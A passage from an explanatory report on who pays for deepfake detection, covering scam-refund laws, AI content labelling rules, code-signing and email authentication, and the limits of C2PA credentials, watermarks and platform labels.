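Two weeks after the closure, TrueMedia published its detection models, its website's source code and a program for checking posts on X. *Open source release* (2025) put them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them, even commercially. The release did not replace the service, because a newsroom would need engineers to run the models and fresh data to keep them accurate. The closure also ended the supply of real examples used for the test set Deepfake-Eval-2024.

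Georgetown University took over TrueMedia in 2025. GeekWire reported that the university would help bring the service back later that year, and visitors to TrueMedia's website can now request access to a test version. The University at Buffalo runs a comparable free site, the DeepFake-o-meter, where visitors can try detectors from several research groups. Universities are more stable hosts than a one-year charity, and the work gives students and researchers data and publications. But universities depend on grants, which more often fund new detectors than repeated updates to old ones.

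WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, provides experts as well as software. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, started in March 2023, passes difficult cases from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders to forensic specialists. WITNESS reports that even advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases the force analysed, often because the files were heavily compressed or the tools had been trained on unsuitable data. A newsroom with only a software subscription would have had no reliable answer in those cases.

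Experts are harder to supply in large numbers than software. When WITNESS looked into admitting more journalists, it said in its *Expression of interest* that this would be "contingent on available resources". It has since set up a regional group for Brazil's election in October 2026. Like TrueMedia, that group has a purpose that donors can easily understand and a date after which they may lose interest.

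### Which victims have a paying protector

Researchers have mostly studied different fakes from the ones companies pay to detect. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Forty-nine were surveys, work on provenance or papers that addressed no specific threat. The other 389 divided as follows.

| Subject of the paper | Papers | Share |
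|---|---|---|
| Face-swaps and talking-head videos of public figures | 276 | 71% |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 29% |
| NCII made by the victim's peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes passed around in private messages | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live deepfakes | 0 | 0% |

Recorded harm looks very different. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 South Korean schools in 2024, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Raza found no documented case of a fake video deciding any of the major national elections of 2024. Journalists and ordinary users exposed most of the political fakes without a detector.

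Raza gives three reasons for the mismatch: reviewers prefer papers that use familiar test sets, researchers can't legally collect or share much sexual material, and fakes of presidents attract more press coverage than fakes of classmates. As a result, researchers have the most data on the fakes that have done the least recorded harm.

The 71% figure is less precise than it looks. Raza assigned papers by keywords without checking a sample by hand, and the collection leaves out much of the work published at security conferences. The category also combines a technique with a type of victim. Raza places Facebook's 2020 contest in the public-figure tradition, although its videos showed paid actors. A detector of swapped faces might also work on a face-swapped sexual image of a private person. Still, these problems are too small to explain the near absence of work on NCII. A respectable number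 of papers cover voices, but nearly all test detection on recordings, whereas a scam victim needs a warning during the call.

Raza compares research with harm and does not ask who would pay to use the results. Adding the payers changes the picture.

| Harm | Who loses most | Who pays for detection now |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice in a call to a bank | The bank, if it has to refund the customer | The bank |
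| Synthetic colleague or job applicant | The employer | The employer |
| Faked photograph in a claim | The insurer | The insurer |
| Cloned voice in a call to a family | The family | Some subscribers to security software |
| Fake speech by a politician | The candidate and the voters | Donors, universities and newsrooms |
| Sexual deepfake | The person shown | Mainly public bodies and charities |

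Voice cloning appears twice because its victims are very different. A bank can buy detection software for all its calls, but a grandparent who gets a call in a grandchild's cloned voice usually has no such software. If researchers followed Raza's advice and built good detectors for live calls, banks would adopt them quickly. Families would benefit only if a telephone company, phone maker or security vendor supplied the detectors.

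More research on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) would face a harder problem, because the victim usually knows that the image is fake and needs someone to remove it and stop its maker. A detector could help a platform find such images before anyone reports them, but only if the platform chose to use it.

### Do tools built for banks help everyone else?

Detectors that companies pay for can also protect people who could not have funded them. In early 2024, Pindrop identified the speech generator behind automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. Years of sales to call centres had paid for the staff and voice data it needed to do this. TrueMedia likewise drew on partners' tools, and Reality Defender's *Deepfake Detection with Two Lines of Code* offers software developers 50 free scans a month.

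Audio detection software is now cheap enough that its price need not keep small organisations from using it, although they still need someone who can interpret an uncertain score. At Modulate's starting price, a newsroom that checks ten hours of audio a month would pay $30 a year. Vendors also have a commercial reason to help with famous cases, because the publicity reaches future customers, but they get much less publicity from an obscure case in a small country.

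These benefits depend on how similar the fakes are. Raza rejects the related argument that a detector able to handle the best fakes of public figures would also handle the cruder ones used in scams and NCII, having found almost no research showing that detectors carry over from video to audio or from recordings to live calls. A bank's voice detector should carry over fairly well to scam calls aimed at families, since both involve live speech over a telephone line. But it can't detect faked sexual images, and the face detectors that employers buy for video calls are trained on people sitting in front of a webcam, so they may do poorly on such images too.

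## Laws that make someone pay

Banks buy detectors because fraud costs them money. Social media platforms lose little when a fake spreads, and victims of sexual deepfakes usually have nobody to buy a detector for them. A law can give companies a reason to pay for detection. It can require a company to refund victims, the maker of a generator to help people recognise its output, or a platform to label, check or remove what its users post.

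### Refunds for scam victims in Britain

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks the victim into making a payment. For example, the criminal may call in the cloned voice of a relative who urgently needs money, though most of these scams need no AI. British consumers lost £460 million to such scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code, and that year they refunded 68% of their customers' losses. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, not counting TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

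Refunds to fraud victims became compulsory in October 2024 for payments between British accounts. The victim's bank must normally refund the money within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the payment bears half the cost. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and may refuse a customer who took too little care, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The lower cap still covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full.

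By March 2026, victims had received £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Frontier Economics used a broader measure that includes many scams outside the rules, and found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses. It also found that scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, from their 2023 level. Payment firms spent an extra £31 million to £42 million a year on detecting and preventing fraud.

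The rule applied to every firm at once, so without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused. But it probably had an effect, because losses fell most at the firms that had previously had the highest fraud rates, and one firm that had rarely refunded victims called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

Some of the fraud may have moved to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover. Scams that sent money to those accounts grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If all of that growth was due to the rule, it cancelled more than half of the £73 million fall. On that assumption, and allowing for a probable fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, Frontier Economics put the overall result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. However, fraud might have grown without the rule.

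### How refunds change the bank's sum

In the earlier example, a bank screened a million calls and caught 90 fakes, each of which would have cost it $10,000. That $10,000, *L* in the formula, depends on who bears the loss. In the table, the detector stays the same and only the bank's share of the loss changes.

| Who bears a $10,000 loss | *L* for the customer's bank | Yearly result before upkeep |
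|---|---|---|
| The customer bears all of it | $0 | $100,000 loss |
| The bank refunds 17% | $1,700 | $53,000 gain |
| The bank refunds 68% | $6,800 | $512,000 gain |
| Two banks share a full refund, as in Britain | $5,000 | $350,000 gain |
| The bank bears all of it | $10,000 | $800,000 gain |

The bank breaks even at an *L* of about $1,100. Splitting a full refund between two banks therefore gives a bank that used to refund nothing a good reason to buy the detector. For a bank that already refunded 68%, *L* falls slightly because the other bank now pays half, but the bank that refunded 68% also becomes liable for half of any stolen money its own customers receive. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing in such cases. Frontier Economics found the clearest change in this area, as firms searched harder for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money.

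The table applies only when the bank can hear the fake call. When a scammer calls a family, the bank sees only the payment that follows, so a voice detector at the bank is no use. British firms mostly responded by monitoring payments and customers more closely. Twelve of the 23 firms studied used outside suppliers, and the founder of one fraud-technology company said that investor pitches now mentioned the banks' liability. The refund rule has thus created steady demand for fraud detection in general, but it gives firms a reason to buy deepfake detection only where that works better than the alternatives.

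### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore makes companies compensate scam victims only if they have breached a specific duty. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024 (Allen & Gledhill, 2024), sets duties for banks and mobile phone operators. If the bank has breached a duty, it compensates the victim. If only the operator has, the operator pays, and if neither has, the victim bears the loss. For example, when an account of at least S$50,000 loses more than half its balance within a day, the bank must block suspicious transfers above S$25,000 or hold them for 24 hours, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims*.

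Under these rules, a bank that has carried out every listed duty has an *L* of zero, no matter how much its customers lose. It knows what to spend money on, but has little reason to try anything that isn't on the list. The framework also covers only unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their login details (IMDA, *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*, 2023). It doesn't compensate someone who sends money after hearing a cloned voice.

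Singapore has since added powers that don't depend on refunds. A law passed in September 2026 lets the police order banks and telecoms companies to share information and disable scam accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). AsiaOne's *New anti-scam Bill empowers authorities to fine online service providers* (2026) reported that the bill also allowed fines of up to S$10 million each time an online service fails to comply.

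Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 extends such duties to digital platforms as well as banks and telecoms companies. These companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and a victim can claim compensation from a company that did not. The duties apply to an industry only once the government has designated it.

In the European Union (EU), banks already bear most losses from payments that the customer never authorised. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to take over and empty an account, the bank must refund the money by the end of the next business day. It may delay only if it has good grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. A judgment of 15 October 2026 confirmed that suspected gross negligence by the customer does not justify a delay, although the bank can try to recover the money later (Court of Justice of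 the European Union's *Payment services* (2026)).

A new EU Payment Services Regulation would extend refunds to some payments that customers made themselves. Member states approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

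Article 59 of the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) covers consumers deceived by a fraudster who posed as their own bank and appeared to use its phone number, email address or other channel. The bank must refund the whole payment unless it can prove fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The article does not cover a call in a grandchild's cloned voice. For unauthorised payments, the regulation is more favourable to banks than the October judgment, because a bank with good reasons to suspect gross negligence could take up to 15 business days to investigate before refunding.

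The regulation would also require telecoms companies to take measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud, including faked caller numbers. Online platforms would have to compensate banks for refunds if they failed to remove fraudulent content after someone reported it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. A platform would owe nothing for a scam that nobody had reported, so this liability would give it a reason to hire people to process reports but little reason to look for fakes itself.

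British platforms face no such liability, although 69% of Britain's scam cases and 30% of the losses begin on them. The Payment Systems Regulator will publish data on the platforms that scammers use most, and plans to consult in December 2026 on collecting such data every year (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026). Bad publicity may have little effect, however. The regulator has published fraud figures for the largest banking groups since October 2023, and Frontier Economics found that banks mainly used them to compare themselves with competitors.

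### Generator companies must recognise their own output

California's AI Transparency Act makes the companies that sell generators pay for a kind of detector. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start from January to 2 August 2026. The company must put a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio its generator produces, and offer a free public tool that recognises this content. The law exempts text. Users can upload a file or give a web address, and other programs can query the tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

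The tool only has to establish whether the company's own generator made or altered an item. The company can do this fairly cheaply because it controls the generator and can add a watermark or signed record for the tool to find. It may be unable to read a competitor's watermark, and it would have to pay to collect samples and retrain a detector to recognise unmarked output from other generators. OpenAI's detector for its own images had the same limit.

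Someone who doesn't know where an image came from therefore has to try many tools. Suppose a newsroom has 100 fake and 100 genuine images. Seventy of the fakes came from the image generators of twelve companies that each offer a free detection tool. The other 30 came from open models, whose files anyone can download and run. If each tool recognises 95% of its own company's output, all twelve together find about 66 of the fakes, and about a quarter of the images that no tool flags are still fake. If each tool also wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine images, the twelve together flag about 6 of the 100 genuine images.

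The EU's rule covers text as well. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with looser rules for art and satire. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The transparency rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* (2026). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

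Article 50 doesn't explicitly require a free detection tool. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine several kinds of marking and let the public check for them free of charge. A company that signs such a code takes on much the same work as one covered by the Californian law.

These laws put the cost of detection on companies that profit from synthetic media. While a company sells its generator, it can pay for the detection tool out of its sales. If it goes bankrupt, its images will continue to circulate, but perhaps nobody will run the tool that recognises them.

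### Labels and checks in India and China

India has come closest to ordering platforms to buy detectors. Its amended rules for online services, which took effect on 20 February 2026, require social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, verify the answers with technical measures, and label synthetic items clearly. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

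China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, let platforms express doubt. Generator companies must add visible or audible labels in many cases, and always put a record in the file's metadata, the technical information stored with it. Platforms then sort uploads by the available evidence:

| What the platform finds | Label it must add |
|---|---|
| A record in the metadata that AI generated the item | AI-generated |
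| No record, but the user declares the item to be AI-generated | Possibly AI-generated |
| No record or declaration, but other traces of AI generation | Suspected AI-generated |

Reading metadata costs almost nothing because the generator company has already added it. Only the last row requires a detector that judges the content itself. That detector only labels a video "suspected", so a false positive does less damage than wrongly removing the video would, though it may still make viewers distrust a genuine video.

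Both countries' rules make someone pay for detection that no one paid for before, but neither country sets a minimum accuracy. A platform can comply with a poor detector if the regulator accepts it.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that do not comply.

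Farid, who worked on early versions of the bill, told Scientific American that it started out as "a pretty good law" and ended up a terrible one. He called the 48-hour window ridiculous, because online "everything happens in the first 90 seconds". He also objected that victims still have to find the images and send the requests themselves, and that the law neither holds the makers of fake-nude apps accountable nor penalises false reports. He expects people to use the law to get lawful material removed.

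The Act's supporters point to how hard it was for victims to get images removed before it passed. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, became a victim of fake nude images in 2023, and some of them stayed on Snapchat for months until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, one of the bill's sponsors, intervened. The Act gives victims the right to have such images removed without a senator's help or a lawsuit. Congress passed it almost unanimously.

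Farid is right that 48 hours is too long to stop classmates from seeing and copying an image. But an image can also resurface for years, whenever someone searches for the victim's name, and removing it on the second day prevents much of that later harm. India now requires platforms to remove intimate images within two hours of a complaint, but such a short deadline leaves little time to check whether the complaint is honest and requires someone to be on duty at night.

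The Act funds hardly any detection of synthetic media. The same rule covers real and fake images, so a platform doesn't need to tell them apart. It needs staff to read requests and software to match copies, both of which are cheaper than a detector. This service is also more useful than detection to a victim who has already found the image.

### What an anti-spam law achieved

Twenty years earlier, the United States passed a similar law for email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which took effect in January 2004. It allowed unsolicited advertising if the message had an honest sender and subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. This made most spam illegal, since most spammers hid who they were. The Act provided no money for spam filters and did not require anyone to run one.

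Spammers mostly ignored the CAN-SPAM Act. The email security company MX Logic found that only about 3% of unsolicited commercial email complied in 2004. A 2009 study of about two million spam messages by the criminologist Alex Kigerl found that the Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam. Email providers could sue under the Act, and Facebook won $873 million from one spammer in 2008, but said it did not expect to collect the money quickly. Companies with a reputation to protect did add unsubscribe links, so the Act improved the advertising that was easiest to deal with, but mail providers kept paying to filter out the rest.

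Rules that require people to label their own deepfakes have the same weakness, because a fraudster using a cloned voice won't comply, even though an advertising agency will. Duties work better when they fall on a company that the authorities can find and fine, such as a bank, a large platform or the maker of a popular generator.

### Cheap compliance and excessive removal

Legal penalties affect which detectors a platform buys. In the earlier example, scanning a million uploads lost a platform $14,000 before upkeep, because each fake it caught saved it only $0.10. Suppose a regulator discovers one in every thousand fakes that the platform misses, and fines it $5,000 for each. Every missed fake then costs the platform an extra $5 on average, so *L* rises to $5.10. The same detector now gains the platform $31,000 before upkeep, and a more accurate detector would increase that gain.

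If the law instead fines platforms for not having a detector, they will buy the cheapest one and set its threshold so high that it flags almost nothing, because any detector satisfies the law. As in the market for lemons, poor products win, but here the buyer doesn't care about quality. A regulator could require a minimum true positive rate and a maximum false positive rate in tests that include recent fakes, but someone would have to pay for new tests every few months.

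Penalties can also be too high, because a platform acts on weaker evidence as *L* rises. The table uses the earlier threshold, *c*/(*c* + *L*), and keeps *c*, the platform's cost of a false alarm, at $1.

| *L* for the platform | Chance of being fake above which it acts |
|---|---|
| $0.10 (no penalty) | 91% |
| $5.10 (the fines above) | 16% |
| $20 (the assumed harm to society) | 4.8% |
| $100 (very high fines) | 1% |

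In the last row, the platform would remove uploads that are almost certainly genuine. Most of the harm would fall on the people who posted them, and *c* doesn't include it. The false reports Farid describes are part of the same problem, since a platform penalized for keeping an image but not for removing it will tend to believe the complaint. Penalties for dishonest reports and a quick appeal would help, but both cost money.

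Any of these duties is harder for small companies because much of the cost is fixed. Under the British refund rule, most firms' yearly refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one firm they rose by 2.6%. The Californian law and India's checking duty avoid this problem by exempting small companies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not exempt small platforms, perhaps because an abuser could move to an exempt one.

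Open models are the largest gap in the duties on generator companies. The Californian law requires companies that license their generators to make licensees keep the hidden disclosures, and to revoke the licence of any who remove them. But a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, and a skilled user can switch off the marking. Refund rules still apply to fraud committed with such a model, and India's checking duty still applies if its output appears on a large platform. If the output has no mark, the platform must pay for a detector that analyses the content itself.

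## Proving origin instead of spotting fakes

Platforms would have much less content to judge if honest sources proved where their material came from. Software publishers have signed their programs since about 2000, and email senders have had similar methods since the mid-2000s, but criminals found ways to abuse both systems.

### Signed programs

A publisher that wants to sign software first buys a certificate from a certification authority, a company that checks the publisher's identity. For each program, the publisher computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. The publisher then distributes the signature and certificate with the program. When a user opens a download, Windows computes the hash again, verifies the signature and checks that the certificate comes from an authority Microsoft trusts. If these checks pass, Windows displays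 the publisher's name. Otherwise, it warns that the publisher is unknown, but the user can usually run the program anyway. Windows is stricter about drivers, the programs that control hardware, and its 64-bit versions have blocked unsigned ones since Vista.

The publisher pays for the certificate. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015), in *Certified PUP*, found prices of $60 to $499 a year. They also examined 356,000 suspicious files from 2006 to early 2015 and divided the signed ones into malware and potentially unwanted programs, such as adware. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, studied 3.2 million signed files of both kinds, most signed after 2017.

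| | Kotzias and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Signed malware with a certificate from a recognised authority | 37% | 17% |
| Signed unwanted programs with such a certificate | 99.8% | 89% |
| Abused certificates that the authorities revoked | 15–17% | 18% |

The two teams drew on different collections, so the table is weak evidence of a trend. But both found a large gap between malware and unwanted programs. Identity checks hinder criminals who need to hide, but not an adware company willing to register a business. One such company, OutBrowse, used 40 firms in six countries to obtain 97 certificates. At list prices, these would have cost about $6,000 to $48,000 a year.

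Attackers can also steal a certificate. The Stuxnet worm included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) identified 72 certificates that had probably been compromised and 27 that authorities had issued to impostors posing as real companies. Eight publishers confirmed a compromise, and five of them had not known about it. Some attackers didn't need a valid signature, because copying a legitimate program's signature onto known malware could stop 34 antivirus products from detecting it.

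Attackers who can't steal a code-signing certificate can buy one. Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) studied four leading underground sellers. According to *P wave of malicious code signing*, some sellers test their certificates by signing harmless programs and uploading them to online malware scanners. Researchers who collected these uploads could predict which certificates criminals would later abuse. Criminals also target the authorities that issue certificates. In April 2026 a criminal group breached DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, and stole code-signing certificates, according to The Hacker News' *code signing* page.

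An authority that learns of abuse can revoke the certificate, but old signatures may remain valid. Windows accepts a signature after its certificate has expired if an independent timestamp shows that the publisher signed in time, because otherwise old software would start to trigger warnings. Under the same rule, if an authority revokes a certificate from June onwards, malware with a timestamp from May still passes. The authority can backdate the revocation to the day it issued the certificate, but then every legitimate program signed with the stolen key also fails. Kim and colleagues estimated that 80% of abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after criminals first used them.

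Microsoft therefore added SmartScreen, which also considers reputation. It checks how widely a file has been downloaded and what else its publisher has released, and warns about programs with little history. Criminals often alter each copy of their malware so that no antivirus signature matches, but this makes every copy rare and more likely to set off the warning. In 2011 Microsoft said that a program had a 25% to 70% chance of being malicious if it set off the warning. New programs from honest developers set it off too. In 2017 these developers could avoid the wait to build a reputation by paying for a certificate with a stricter identity check.

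These studies examined the abuse of code signing, so none of them measured how many infections it prevented. They do show that signing alone was not enough. Windows still needed an antivirus program for the malware that got through.

### A forged email, step by step

Email was built without any check on the sender's name. Suppose a fraudster wants to send an invoice that seems to come from billing@bank.example. The fraudster owns the domain crook.example and a server at 203.0.113.7. An email has two sender addresses, the "From" address that the recipient sees and a return address where servers report failed deliveries. The fraudster puts the bank's address in the "From" line and uses crook.example for the return address. The receiving server then makes three checks, using records that domain owners publish in the DNS.

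1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers allowed to send a domain's mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the return address, crook.example. It finds 203.0.113.7 there, so the message passes.
2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature on the message. The fraudster has signed as crook.example and published the matching key, so the message passes again.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) compares the domain in the "From" line with the domains that passed. Neither pass was for bank.example, so the message fails.

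The server then looks up bank.example's policy for such failures. If the policy is "reject", the server refuses the message. If it is "quarantine", the message goes to the spam folder. If it is "none", the server treats the message like any other mail, and the bank only receives reports about the forgery.

The fraudster can get around these checks by registering bank-billing.example and publishing correct records for it. The next invoice passes all three because it does come from bank-billing.example. Authentication proves which domain sent a message, but not that the domain's owner is honest. In 2023 Cloudflare, which sells email filtering, reported that 89% of unwanted messages passed at least one of the three checks.

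### Why bulk senders finally signed

SPF and DKIM were available by 2007 and DMARC by 2012, but few organisations used all three. A 2015 study led by the computer scientist Zakir Durumeric found that only 1.1% of more than 700,000 mail servers had a DMARC policy.

Senders had to do the work of authenticating email, while much of the benefit went to recipients. A company might send mail through separate services for payroll, newsletters and customer support, and if it left one off its SPF list, receivers might refuse genuine messages. Forwarding also breaks SPF, because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break the DKIM signature. When Yahoo adopted a "reject" policy for its own domain in 2014, many mailing lists could no longer deliver messages from Yahoo users. Mail providers couldn't refuse unauthenticated mail while so much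 of it was genuine.

Google and Yahoo broke this deadlock in February 2024. Google required anyone sending at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, although a DMARC policy of "none" was enough. These senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribe in marketing messages and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Those who did not comply risked having their mail delayed or refused. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in 2025.

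Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. But Kaspersky estimated that spam made up 45.6% of all email in 2023, 47.3% in 2024 and 45.0% in 2025, which gives no sign that spammers gave up. These estimates include blocked mail as well as delivered mail, so they can't show whether less spam reached inboxes.

The limit on complaints may matter more than the signatures. A provider can count complaints against a domain only if it knows that the domain sent the messages. Authentication gives each sender a lasting identity, so a spammer who gets a bad reputation has to register another domain and build its reputation from scratch. The provider still needs its filter for new domains and for legitimate ones that criminals have taken over.

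### Content Credentials, from camera to screen

The scheme for photographs and videos resembles code signing. A camera that supports the C2PA standard creates and signs a manifest, which records the device, the time the picture was taken and a hash of the image. If someone crops the picture in an editing program that also supports the standard, the program adds its own signed record of the change. An image generator can sign a statement that AI made the image. To check an image, a platform or website recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera with this feature was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023.

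A valid record proves less than many viewers may assume. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that the signature shows that a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the statements in it can still be false. Even a true record can mislead. Someone who photographs a deepfake displayed on a good screen gets a correctly signed photograph, because a camera did take it.

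In 2019 Jay Stokes of Microsoft Research warned that a stolen certificate would be hard to withdraw from cameras. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure. Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation, because the standard makes checking for it optional.

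Golaszewski and colleagues found other gaps. They could replace the timestamp on a signed image without the checking tools giving a warning. They also managed to change the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone's signature did not cover that part of the file. An image from an Arizona government pilot project passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Version 2.3 of the standard fixed some of the problems they had reported, but version 2.4, from April 2026, fixed none of the rest. They advise against relying on Content Credentials yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

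The most common failure is that the record of a file's origin gets lost. A screenshot is a new file without one, and most platforms strip the record when they process an upload.

### Watermarks, from generation to check

A watermark is part of the image, so it can survive when a manifest is lost. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels or a recording's sound by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. The mark often remains after someone compresses or crops the image. It can hold little more than an identification number, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that this can be enough to find a full record stored elsewhere.

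A determined attacker can remove a watermark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that removed watermarks almost completely with little damage to the image or sound. An attacker can also use a watermark to discredit a genuine photograph. For example, they could upload a real picture of a protest to an AI editor and erase a small patch of sky. The editor adds its watermark, and a tool that checks only for the watermark then reports the whole picture as AI-generated or AI-modified. A complete manifest would show the original and the region that changed.

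The detection dilemma also applies to the checking tools, since attackers can use a public one to test whether they have removed a mark. Each tool also covers only some generators. OpenAI has adopted SynthID, but Google's Gemini recognises only marks from Google's own generators, according to Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026). A journalist who wants to check a ChatGPT image therefore has to use OpenAI's tool.

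Many companies were slow to offer a detection tool. Meta and TikTok introduced theirs in 2026, according to EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters. In August 2026, just after the Californian law took effect, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies whose generators were large enough for the law to apply. Seven appeared to have no public tool. Only one of the other six companies had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator.

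### Microsoft's assessment

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its doubts about the technology carry some weight. Young and colleagues at Microsoft concluded that no method is foolproof. They considered an image with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, which is a hash of the image's general appearance that stays the same after small changes. Each of the three can pass or fail in several ways, and they found 60 possible combinations of results. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one its source had signed.

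Some combinations are far more common than others, so this doesn't mean that a third of images would pass. All 20 require the file to match the signed original exactly, as recorded in either a manifest that is still attached or a stored one found through the watermark. Compressing an upload changes the file, so a platform that does this would have to check the record first and then pass the result of that check on to viewers.

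Young and colleagues have less confidence in ordinary offline cameras and personal computers, because the owner controls the device and may be able to make it sign false statements. Phones are easier to secure. Young and colleagues recommend secure hardware for cameras and would show the public only high-confidence results.

They also expect open models to produce malicious images with no marks, and for these they recommend detectors that judge the content. They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators if nobody is trying to fool them. But they warn that the better a detector becomes, the more people will trust it when it is wrong.

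### Do platforms show the labels?

Marks inform viewers only if platforms read them. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, uploaded AI-generated images and videos to five platforms in 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. Farid told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

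Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten generators for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), but only the eight videos went to YouTube.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
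| X | – | 41% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |

The September test was small and used a different mix of generators, so the increases are uncertain, but platforms seem to be improving. Overall, they labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Fifteen of the 17 files had a machine-readable mark, so missing marks did not cause most of the failures.

Some failures came from companies using different formats. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its AI website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta marked them in another metadata field, and IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* concluded that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not reading that field.

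Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the metadata, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect had survived. Someone who saved one of these videos and posted it elsewhere would therefore pass on the watermark but usually not the signed record.

Platforms did worse with posts by ordinary users. The researchers searched for subjects such as war, floods and Trump, and examined 400 of the posts they found. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) had an AI label. They could have missed the best fakes, which would make the true share with a label even lower. People who want to deceive may remove the marks or choose a generator that adds none, so tests with unaltered files probably overstate how well labelling works against them.

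Platforms can also mistakenly label people's own work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such labels. YouTube, which added an internal detection system in May 2026, lets creators remove labels based on that system's results, but not those based on more reliable signals. This protects honest creators from false positives, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels.

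### Could a platform refuse unsigned photographs?

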